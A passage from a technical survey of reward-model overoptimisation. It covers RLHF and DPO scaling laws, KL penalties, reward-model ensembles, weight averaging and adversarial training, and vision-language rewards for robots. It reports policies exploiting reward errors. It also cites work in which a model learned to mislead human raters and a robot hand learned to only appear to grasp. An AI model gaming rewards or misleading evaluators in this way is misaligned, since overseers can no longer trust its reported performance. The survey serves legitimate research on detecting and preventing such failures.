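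Conversely, they proved that if very large errors are exponentially rare and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without bound. Tests on two open reward models mostly suggested that their rewards have light tails. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense found text so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality. In the table above, errors depend on quality because only bad answers are overrated, and the policy fails even though no error is larger than 3.

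Optimisation can also make one kind of failure more common even as success rises. Luo and colleagues used Robometer, a reward model that scores camera frames, to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often, by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures nearly unchanged. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of those failures were attempts that made no progress. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer attempts scored far above the average attempt, so optimisation made them more common along with the successes.

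Choosing the more accurate reward model can even produce a worse policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge which of two stories is better, some by reasoning first and some by giving only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on held-out pairs at all five model sizes. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating. With judges and a policy of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 points on an Elo-like scale, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

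### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs. They raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that true quality still falls under these methods, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit.

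They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with other loss functions. They ran each method at seven penalty strengths and measured quality by having GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With a weak penalty, the models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

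Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the law, so the data aren't evidence for the logarithm. For each model size, accuracy on preference pairs gave almost no information about the quality of the summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to the training loss, which does not determine a single best policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which the reference policy makes equally likely. The data contain one comparison preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. The loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely, and it does not depend on C. A policy with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% therefore fits the data as well as one with 5%, 5% and 90%. Real datasets compare a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so a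 great many policies fit them equally well. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. A developer with a separate reward model can inspect its scores before training a policy on them, but these methods train the policy directly, so an error about C changes it immediately.

### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found clean trends for proxy size but not for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on the KL divergence, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

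√(min(log M, K)).

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. When K is below log M, the policy could safely move further from its starting point. Beyond that, the comparisons do not contain enough information to guide it, and further optimisation risks following errors. The KL budget K should therefore grow with log M.

The proof models optimisation as picking the highest-scoring answer from many. Each possible answer has an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and suits a given prompt with probability p. Two separate arguments bound the gain.

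The limit from K starts with a policy that knows nothing about the rewards. A standard inequality says that, for any quantity f, its average under a new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Let f be t times the reward's excess over its mean, for any positive t. For a bell curve, the logarithm is then at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

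The best choice of t makes the right-hand side σ√(2K). This explains why gains start out proportional to d.

The number of comparisons, M, limits the average gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Choosing any other answer brings an average gain of zero, since the data contain no information about it. At best, the policy finds the top answer among those 2pM, and the highest of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The exact limit is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

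A policy can come close to these limits. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers and so rank them all. When M and K are large, choosing the best suitable answer gives a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit. Aouad and colleagues proved that the same form holds when label noise follows the Bradley–Terry model.

The experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of training comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. Each proxy chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the highest average gold reward reached as the number of answers grew was recorded. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √(log M) curve also fitted well with larger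 proxies, with a KL penalty in place of best-of-n, and when noise reversed a third of the labels. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish √(log M) from log M only for the two larger proxies. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

The law implies steeply diminishing returns. The logarithm of 600 is 6.4 and that of 300,000 is 12.6, so 500 times as much data multiplies the gain by √(12.6/6.4), or about 1.4. Doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion, comparisons. These figures come from the theory, and the experiment did not measure the ratio because the fitted curves include a free constant. The ratio also assumes that every answer suits every prompt. If only 1% do, the exact limit rises by a factor of 1.8 instead.

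In the proof, a comparison teaches the policy only about the answers in it, but all the test prompts in the experiment were new, so all the gain came from the network's ability to generalise from other answers. The theory represents that ability by a single number, p. The curve fits anyway, but the proof does not show that a reward model with better representations must have the same limit. The experiment also added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it can't show the effect of more comparisons on the same prompts. Finally, the researchers used the gold reward to find each peak, and a developer without one would have to guess where to stop.

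### What a gold reward model cannot show

In all these curves, "true" quality means the score of another model, which can also be wrong. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, scored "a pothole" above "a sponge", the right answer to the riddle. If a policy finds answers that both the proxy and the gold model overrate, both scores rise and the experiment records an improvement. The two models are likely to share errors if their architectures and pretraining are similar, and Gao and colleagues give such correlated errors as a reason their results might not carry over to people.

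A gold model can also be unreliable on text from a heavily optimised policy, where the experiment most depends on it. Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with 79% of the held-out preferences they inferred from Reddit votes. Those votes were on stories written by people, and the researchers point out that the figure doesn't establish how well the model judges stories from such a policy.

Human ratings confirm the early part of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated and gave more weight to those with high proxy scores. Close to the starting point, the human-rated gain follows Ad + Bd², the same form as the best-of-n law. A depends on how closely the proxy tracks the ratings overall, and B on how good the items with extreme proxy scores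 are, so two proxies with the same overall correlation can have different curves. When estimated from 30% of the items, A and B together predicted the gain on the rest better than A alone. But the test stopped at 0.1 nats, short of the 0.19 reached by choosing the better of two answers, so it does not cover the peak or the fall.

People can approve of an answer that is not what they want. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Their experiment couldn't capture such errors even with a perfect copy of the labellers, because its labels are correct by definition. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured the gap between approval and correctness on questions and programming tasks with known answers. When the model was rewarded for correctness, it gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only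 slightly or fell. Training with an imperfect reward raised approval much more, but people also accepted a larger share of wrong answers.

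## Methods to stop a policy exploiting reward errors, from 2023

When collecting new labels throughout training is impractical, developers need other ways to keep a policy from exploiting a frozen reward model. Researchers have tested several since 2023.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty relies on the reward model being most accurate near the reference policy. It doesn't correct the reward model's errors, because it penalises the policy equally for making good and bad rare answers more common. Suppose the reference policy writes an unusually clear explanation once in 10,000 attempts and a piece of convincing nonsense equally often, and the reward model scores both 2 points above everything else. The optimised policy will then produce the two equally often at any value of β, each about 0.5% of the time at β = 0.5 and about 41% of the time at β = 0.2.

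Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the answers people labelled often come from models other than the reference policy. In that case, keeping the policy close to the reference policy doesn't keep it close to the reward model's training data.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and reversed a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty of β = 0.2 to stop the gold reward from falling during training, and this considerably limited the policy's final quality. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, stopping the run early had much the same effect as a penalty, but one can't tell from the proxy reward when to stop.

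Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived an exact formula for the true reward lost by optimising a flawed reward model. The formula exponentiates reward errors along with the rewards, so halving β, the weight on the KL penalty, squares the errors' effect on an answer's odds.

Their formula can also be used to forecast the result before training. A developer scores a sample of the reference policy's answers with both the reward model and a gold standard, then weights each answer by exp(proxy reward/β). The weighted average of the gold scores estimates the true quality of the optimised policy, and repeating the calculation for other values of β takes almost no extra computation. In tests with a single reward, the estimates typically settled with fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt, but needed more when β was small. A sample of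 that size would usually miss the nonsense that appears once in 10,000 attempts, so the forecast is weakest for rare errors.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found that trained policies earn less reward than they could within the KL divergence a penalty allows. On summarization and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, fell well short, as did DPO.

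Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can also fail outright if the reward has a heavy tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which gives a larger penalty for making very rare answers common. An answer's probability then grows as a power of its reward instead of exponentially. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, this limits how far the proxy reward can rise at a given divergence, but it doesn't guarantee that the true reward rises too.

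### Three sources of error in a measured score

Developers estimate the penalised objective by drawing n prompts and K answers to each, then averaging the reward minus β times the log ratio, log(π(y)/π₀(y)). A few answers with extreme ratios can dominate this average, so many developers clip the log ratio to between −τ and τ. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He bound the gap between this estimate and the true objective by splitting it into three parts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and s stands for √(log(4/δ) / 2n).

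| Source of error | Upper bound | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2βτ) × (s + s/√K) | More prompts and answers |
| Reward shift | C × √L | A more accurate reward model, or labels on answers closer to the policy's |
| Clipping | β × the average amount by which clipping changes the log ratio | A higher τ |

L is the reward model's average squared error on its training distribution. C measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. It is calculated by dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability in the training distribution, averaging the squares of these ratios over the training distribution, and taking the square root.

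With 1,000 prompts, four answers to each, β = 0.1, τ = 10 and 95% confidence, the sampling error is at most 0.21. Suppose the reward model's typical error is 0.05 and the policy gives half its answers in a style that made up 1% of the training distribution. Then C is about 5, and the limit on the reward-shift error is about 0.25. Using four times as many prompts would halve the limit on the sampling error but would not change the limit on the reward-shift error.

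Clipping at a low τ makes the average less variable but biases the estimate of the penalty, and more samples don't remove the bias. The combined bound is tightest when the share of clipped answers is 2(s + s/√K), which is 14% in this example. This share shrinks as the sample grows.

The analysis also helps explain why early stopping is hard. Choosing the best of 20 saved versions of the policy on the same 1,000 prompts raises the sampling limit only from 0.21 to 0.29. Reward shift is the larger danger, because the version with the highest measured score may be the one that exploits the reward model most.

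These results are theoretical, and developers can't simply calculate the bound for their own policy because L depends on the true rewards, which they can't determine from preference pairs. C also has no finite value if the policy gives answers that the training distribution could never have produced.

### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, on the assumption that they make different mistakes. Christiano and colleagues averaged three in 2017. An average is still open to exploitation, because one member's very high score can outweigh sensible scores from the others. Coste and colleagues therefore tested two more cautious rules, taking the lowest score in the ensemble and subtracting a multiple of the variance between members from the mean:

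mean of r − λ × variance of r.

The table works through three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Off-topic | −1 | 4.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Padded list | 0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Model 1 on its own ranks the off-topic answer above the helpful one, and so does the mean. Both cautious rules rank the helpful answer higher. But all three models overrate the padded list by about 2 points, and every rule ranks it first. The variance does not reveal this error because the models agree.

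Coste and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models from the same pretrained network, changing only the random starting weights of the score head and the order of the data. They tested two cautious rules for combining the five scores. One takes the lowest score, and the other takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. They measured quality with a "gold" reward from a larger model that stood in for human judgement. With best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, the gold reward never fell under either rule, even at n = 12,500. Using the mean alone led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. For reward models with 44 million parameters, final quality was about 30% higher than with single models when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy.

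In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality, whereas a single model had needed a penalty 20 times as strong. Adding a fourth model to the ensemble clearly helped, but a fifth made little further difference.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time when each picked the best of 16 answers.

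Fine-tuning the same pretrained network several times gives an ensemble with too little variety. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, quality as measured by a larger reward model fell least often with separately pretrained members.

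Taking the minimum or median also needs an adjustment that the mean doesn't. After Bradley–Terry training, each model's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by a different constant, so the lowest score may simply come from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss to pull the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

Even the separately pretrained models shared errors. Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data, but in about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the post. When rewarded for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate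 it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The source of the preference labels probably explains much of the disagreement between the two experiments. Coste and colleagues took labels from a gold model and added errors at random, so the labels contained no systematic mistakes for the ensemble members to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks. Their choice of judge also mattered, because a judge trained on the same preferences as the ensemble detected less exploitation than a language model not trained on them.

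Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, as members trained in the same way join an ensemble, the true reward of a policy trained on their average reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all such models. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members. The policy therefore approaches the best one possible if the average of all such models is right, but if that average overrates padded lists, adding members makes the policy more reliably wrong. The theorem is little help in choosing how many members to use, because a constant in its bound can reach about 5 billion when rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1.

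Reward models from different developers can share weaknesses, although combining them might add variety. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of a good answer and one written to exploit reward models. On average, they chose the good answer 68% to 84% of the time. When the exploit was to remove hedges, one model chose the good answer only 21% of the time and another 40%, so averaging those two would probably not help. Larger models were not always better, as one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

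Running five reward models on every answer takes about five times the memory and computation of running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead puts three score heads on one network. In its tests, this did about as well as three separate models and needed one pass through the data rather than three. But the heads use the same representation, so an error in it should affect all three.

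### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, also train several reward models, but then average their weights to make a single network, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. The average is at least as accurate as the individual models because they all start from the same pretrained network and stay close enough together. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. To make the models differ, the researchers vary the order of the data, the learning rate and the point in earlier fine-tuning from which each model starts.

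A simplified two-layer model suggests why averaging weights can work better than averaging scores. Suppose one training run in five learns a feature that is useful only for memorising some wrong labels. Averaging the scores leaves the feature with a fifth of its influence. Averaging the weights shrinks both the detector for the feature and the score head's weight on it to a fifth, so its influence falls to 1/25. A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence under both methods.

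To test this, Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels. The weight average reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score average did, and it was slightly more accurate on new summaries from other policies.

They then trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. The best one, trained against an average of six reward models, beat a policy trained against the best single model 79.4% of the time. The same large language model labelled the training data and judged the summaries, so this result measures how well the policy matched that model's preferences, including any biases. True quality, as scored by a separate, larger reward model, still collapsed eventually. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak score.

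The best KL penalty was weaker than for a single model, so the policy could safely move further from its starting point. But weight averaging leaves only one network, so disagreement between models can no longer serve as a warning, as it does in an ensemble. Ramé and colleagues also acknowledge that if every model relies on length, the average probably will too.

### Training on answers that fool the reward model

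The methods so far leave the training data as they are. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, add examples of the reward model's own mistakes. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to find answers that the target reward model overrates and a second reward model doesn't:

1. The attacking policy writes an answer, and both reward models score it.
2. If the target's score r₁ is above its average for the starting policy's answers to that prompt, the attacker earns r₁ − λr₂, where r₂ is the second model's score. Otherwise it earns a much lower reward.
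3. A filter keeps only answers on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers.
4. Each remaining answer becomes the rejected half of a new preference pair, with an above-average ordinary answer as the chosen half.
5. The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat the attack on it.

The weight λ was between 8 and 12. In the three-model example, with model 1 as the target, model 2 as the check and λ = 10, the attacker's reward is 4.0 + 4 = 8 for the off-topic answer and 2.0 − 22 = −20 for the padded list. The attacker therefore learns to avoid the padded list.

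Adv-RM found errors in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively, compared with at most 24% for the best alternative attack. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all to the other models, so most of the errors were specific to one model.

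Bukharin and colleagues also used these attacks to test how well disagreement predicts quality. Its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on the attacker's answers. Penalising small disagreements therefore mostly adds noise, but large disagreements are a useful warning. This supports using disagreement to find bad examples more than subtracting it from every reward.

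After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. With human preference data, policies trained against the new reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained the ordinary way, whose quality peaked at about 80 steps. Training was also more stable with Adv-RM than with ensembles. In the test with a gold reward model, peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is a wider margin for error in deciding when to stop. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, probably because the attacks resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

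### Cost and the errors each method can detect

| Method | Main cost | Errors it acts on | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Rules out some good changes | Any that require a large move from the reference policy, without identifying them | Overrated answers that the reference policy already gives often |
| Ensemble | Running every member on every answer, and separate pretraining for the most varied version | Those on which members disagree | Those that members share |
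| Weight averaging | Training several models, but running only one | Those that few training runs learn, such as memorised wrong labels | Those that most runs learn |
| Adversarial training | 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training | Those that a second model recognises | Those that both models share |

Of these methods, only the KL penalty limits the damage from an error shared by every reward model, because it doesn't depend on detecting the error. It also combines well with the others, as Coste and colleagues showed in an experiment with a small penalty.

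Detecting an error that the reward models share requires information from outside them, such as new human labels on the policy's answers. A simple count is sometimes enough, but someone has to notice the pattern first. Eisenstein and colleagues noticed that the trained policy's answers contained more lists than the labelled ones, then measured the excess with a text-matching rule.

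## Robot rewards from vision-language models, from 2023

Most of the robot rewards described so far apply to a single task, so each new task needs new demonstrations or comparisons. Vision-language models, networks trained on images and text together, could remove much of this work. An engineer describes the task in a sentence, and the model scores how well the camera images match that description.

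### Comparing an image with a sentence

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simple form of this idea. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, or embeddings, of the same length. CLIP's training on captioned images pulls the embedding of each image towards that of its caption. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

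R = (t · v) / (|t| × |v|),

where t is the embedding of the task sentence and v that of the current camera image. Suppose the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). An image with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) then earns 0.96, and one with the embedding (1, 0) earns 0.6. The method needs no human labels and no training on robot data.

The researchers tried to teach a simulated humanoid eight poses. It had a 100% success rate at kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, but failed every attempt to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish the two arm poses from ordinary standing, and that the simulated robot's round feet made standing on one leg very hard or impossible. These success rates are rough, because one researcher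 judged all the attempts and counted one as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

The results depended heavily on how the simulation looked. With its original graphics, the robot knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. CLIP learned from pictures on the web, so plain computer graphics are out of distribution for it. The size of the CLIP model also mattered. The robot never knelt successfully with the three smaller models tested, but succeeded in 100% of attempts with the largest, even though the reward's agreement with human labels improved smoothly with size.

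A single image can show a pose, but most useful tasks take many steps. Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, tested several models on recordings of household tasks and found that CLIP's scores tended not to correlate with progress. In one recording, a robot looked for a laptop that was initially out of sight. Until the laptop appears, the images contain little that matches the task description, even if the robot is heading the right way.

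### RoboReward and the shortage of failures

Later researchers trained vision-language models on videos of robots. The main obstacle was a shortage of examples of failure, because people collect most robot data for policies to imitate and so record mainly successes. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates examples of failure from recorded successes.

Their reward model takes a text description of the task and a video of the whole attempt, and scores the final state from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The researchers chose this scale after an experiment in simulation, in which policies trained on learned progress scores did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, while those trained on learned predictions of success or failure did much worse.

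Examples with low scores came from three sources:

1. **Changed instructions.** The video stays the same, but a language model writes a different task for it. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes partial progress for "place the pepper on the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot".
2. **Shortened videos.** The instruction stays the same, but the video stops before the robot has finished.
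3. **Real failures.** RoboArena, a collection of robot trials, includes failed attempts that people had scored.

OpenAI's GPT-5 mini checked the labels and rejected those that did not match the video. This left 45,072 training examples, which Lee and colleagues used to train the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A person also checked each example in the test set, leaving 2,831 from 14 types of robot. No task description appears in both the training and the test data.

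The table shows the average distance between the predicted and correct scores for some of the 22 models tested. A lower distance is better. The general models all date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | All test data | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
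| Qwen3-VL 8B, without robot training | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The scores in the first column are probably too favorable to GPT-5 mini, which helped write the changed instructions and check the labels, and to RoboReward, which learned from labels made the same way. In RoboArena, where people scored the attempts, RoboReward 8B still came first, but its lead over the same model without robot training shrank from 0.23 to 0.08.

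Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train policies on a real robot arm. RoboReward's training data did not include either task or its setting, although about 3,800 examples showed the same type of arm. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
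| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Training with RoboReward's scores produced about two thirds of the improvement that human rewards did on the first task and seven eighths on the second. This is strong evidence that its scores are good enough to train on, at least for short tasks and a familiar type of robot.

### Scoring frames during the attempt

RoboReward gives the policy no feedback until the attempt is over. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) scores frames during the attempt with three models, all built on Qwen3-VL 8B. The first compares the current frame with an earlier one and returns +1 or −1. The second estimates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the third returns 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise.

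The labels come from the timing of the frames, so a frame 40% of the way through a successful video counts as 40% progress. This avoided the cost of human labels and let the researchers draw on 24 sources of video, but elapsed time doesn't always match progress. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an expert policy that moves away from a drawer before closing it. A model trained on the timing of that video would reward moving away.

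The progress model's average error against the timing labels was 0.30, down from 0.38 before training. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of only 0.27 if the test frames were spread evenly over each video. The model was much better at ranking. In simulated attempts, it ordered pairs correctly 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the policy that produced the attempts.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines timing labels with comparisons between whole attempts. The model learns only that a successful attempt is better than a failed one at the same task, so nobody has to decide how much progress the failed attempt made. Liang and colleagues also play successful videos partly in reverse, to show progress being undone, and pair videos with the wrong instruction. The model receives eight frames of each attempt, whatever its length, so it can't use length as a shortcut.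 In six unfamiliar scenes at three institutions, Robometer's rankings had a 14% higher correlation with the correct ones than those of earlier models.

Wu and colleagues compared these rewards by using each to improve the same policy on simulated tasks that were new to their reward models. They updated the score every ten steps.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
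| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% |
| Large Reward Models, completion | 57.0% |
| Large Reward Models, comparison | 56.6% |
| Large Reward Models, all three added | 55.3% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The differences are small, and the researchers trained only one policy with each reward, so the order of the learned rewards is uncertain. RoboReward's result is still a useful warning. The model had the lowest error on its own benchmark, but Lee and colleagues designed it to score finished attempts, and here it scored unfinished ones.

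On four real tasks, Wu and colleagues used the progress scores more safely, to choose which of 60 recorded attempts a policy should imitate. Success rates rose on all four, by 12 to 80 percentage points. When Qwen3-VL without the extra training chose the attempts, success fell from 47% to 18% at opening a drawer and from 43% to 32% at stacking a can on a cube. But it did slightly better than the trained model at pulling a tissue from a box (95% compared with 88%).

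### New wording, scenes, tasks and robots

A reward model can generalise well to some changes and badly to others, and new wording seems to be the easiest for it to handle. Rewarding DINO is a small network that takes the embeddings of two camera images and a sentence as input. Krack and colleagues trained it on 24 simulated tasks with known rewards, using several wordings of each instruction. Its accuracy at ranking pairs of images fell by only 0.002 on unfamiliar paraphrases.

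Paraphrases keep an instruction's meaning, but a reward model must also detect small wording changes that change the task. When RoboReward 4B was trained without the changed instructions and shortened videos, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, though its error on RoboArena hardly changed. Outside RoboArena, every remaining training video was a success with a score of 5, so the model could fit those videos without using the instruction.

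New objects and scenes are harder. *RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model, a network that predicts future camera images. The world model generates a video of the finished task from the first image and the instruction. The reward is the similarity between the current image and the video's final image, plus a bonus when the world model predicts that the task is done.

Tang and colleagues compared this reward with two simpler ones on a successful attempt in a new scene. The first came from a small separate network that scored images. It had never trained on that scene, and it produced what they call a "meaningless reward". The second came from a score head on the world model's internal representation and did somewhat better. The reward based on the generated image still worked, as did a handwritten rule that used the simulator's exact measurements. The comparison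 covers only one attempt, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

Tang and colleagues also trained policies to pick up objects and put them in a container. In new scenes, the policy trained inside the world model succeeded 84.1% of the time, compared with 54.5% for one trained in an ordinary simulator with the handwritten reward. Much of that gain may not come from the reward, because the world model also let the policy practise in many more scenes.

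Extra training on robot data can make a model worse in some scenes. On one set of household tasks, which included setting a table and making coffee, RoboReward 8B had an average error of 1.20, compared with 0.70 for Qwen3-VL 8B, the model it was trained from.

Krack and colleagues ran the clearest test on new tasks, training Rewarding DINO on opening a drawer but not on closing one. Its accuracy at ranking pairs was 0.93 on familiar tasks but 0.51 on closing the drawer, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. Part of the drop is due to the test, because the true reward for closing the drawer is mostly 0 or 1, while the predicted reward varies all the time. On expert attempts, the rank correlation fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72. The model could therefore track an expert robot's progress on the new task, but its scores for random movement were mostly uninformative.

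Yong and colleagues worked on long tasks in simulated houses, such as "find something I can sit on". A language model used a description of the whole house to split each task into subgoals, and a vision-language model, Amazon's Nova Pro, estimated progress through them. They used these estimates as a reward only at the start of training, to give the policy's value function (its estimate of future reward) a better starting point. After that, the policy received a large reward for completing the task and a small one for low uncertainty in its choice of actions.

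The success rate on that task, which was new to the policy, was 90.1%, compared with 79.7% for a similar method that rewarded only completion. The gain was only one percentage point on instructions such as "find the largest apple". The vision-language model may not have been essential to the larger gain, since the success rate was 89.7% with only the reward for certainty and 89.0% with only the model's progress estimates.

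There is less evidence about new robot bodies. RoboReward's test set covers 14 types of robot, but all of them also appear in its training data. The three rarest have fewer than 170 training examples each. RoboReward 8B's average error was 0.47 and 0.49 on two of them but 1.39 on the third, a pair of arms that handles towels. General models also did badly on that pair, so the cause may be the towels, which have no fixed shape, rather than the unfamiliar body. A proper test of new bodies would leave one type of robot out of training.

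### Typical errors and their effect on a policy

Lee and colleagues examined mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. In one video, the gripper held a toy monkey above a towel without putting it down, and the model scored the attempt 5 out of 5. A policy trained on such scores gets no extra reward for letting go of the toy. Luo and colleagues saw a similar effect with Robometer, where training made the robot open the wrong drawer more often.

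In another video, the gripper slipped past the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the score was again 5. When prompted to describe the video, the model generated a description in which the fingers closed around the handle and pulled. Contact is hard to see, especially when the gripper hides the handle, and the model apparently based this on what usually happens next. A policy trained on such scores can learn to reach for the handle without gripping it.

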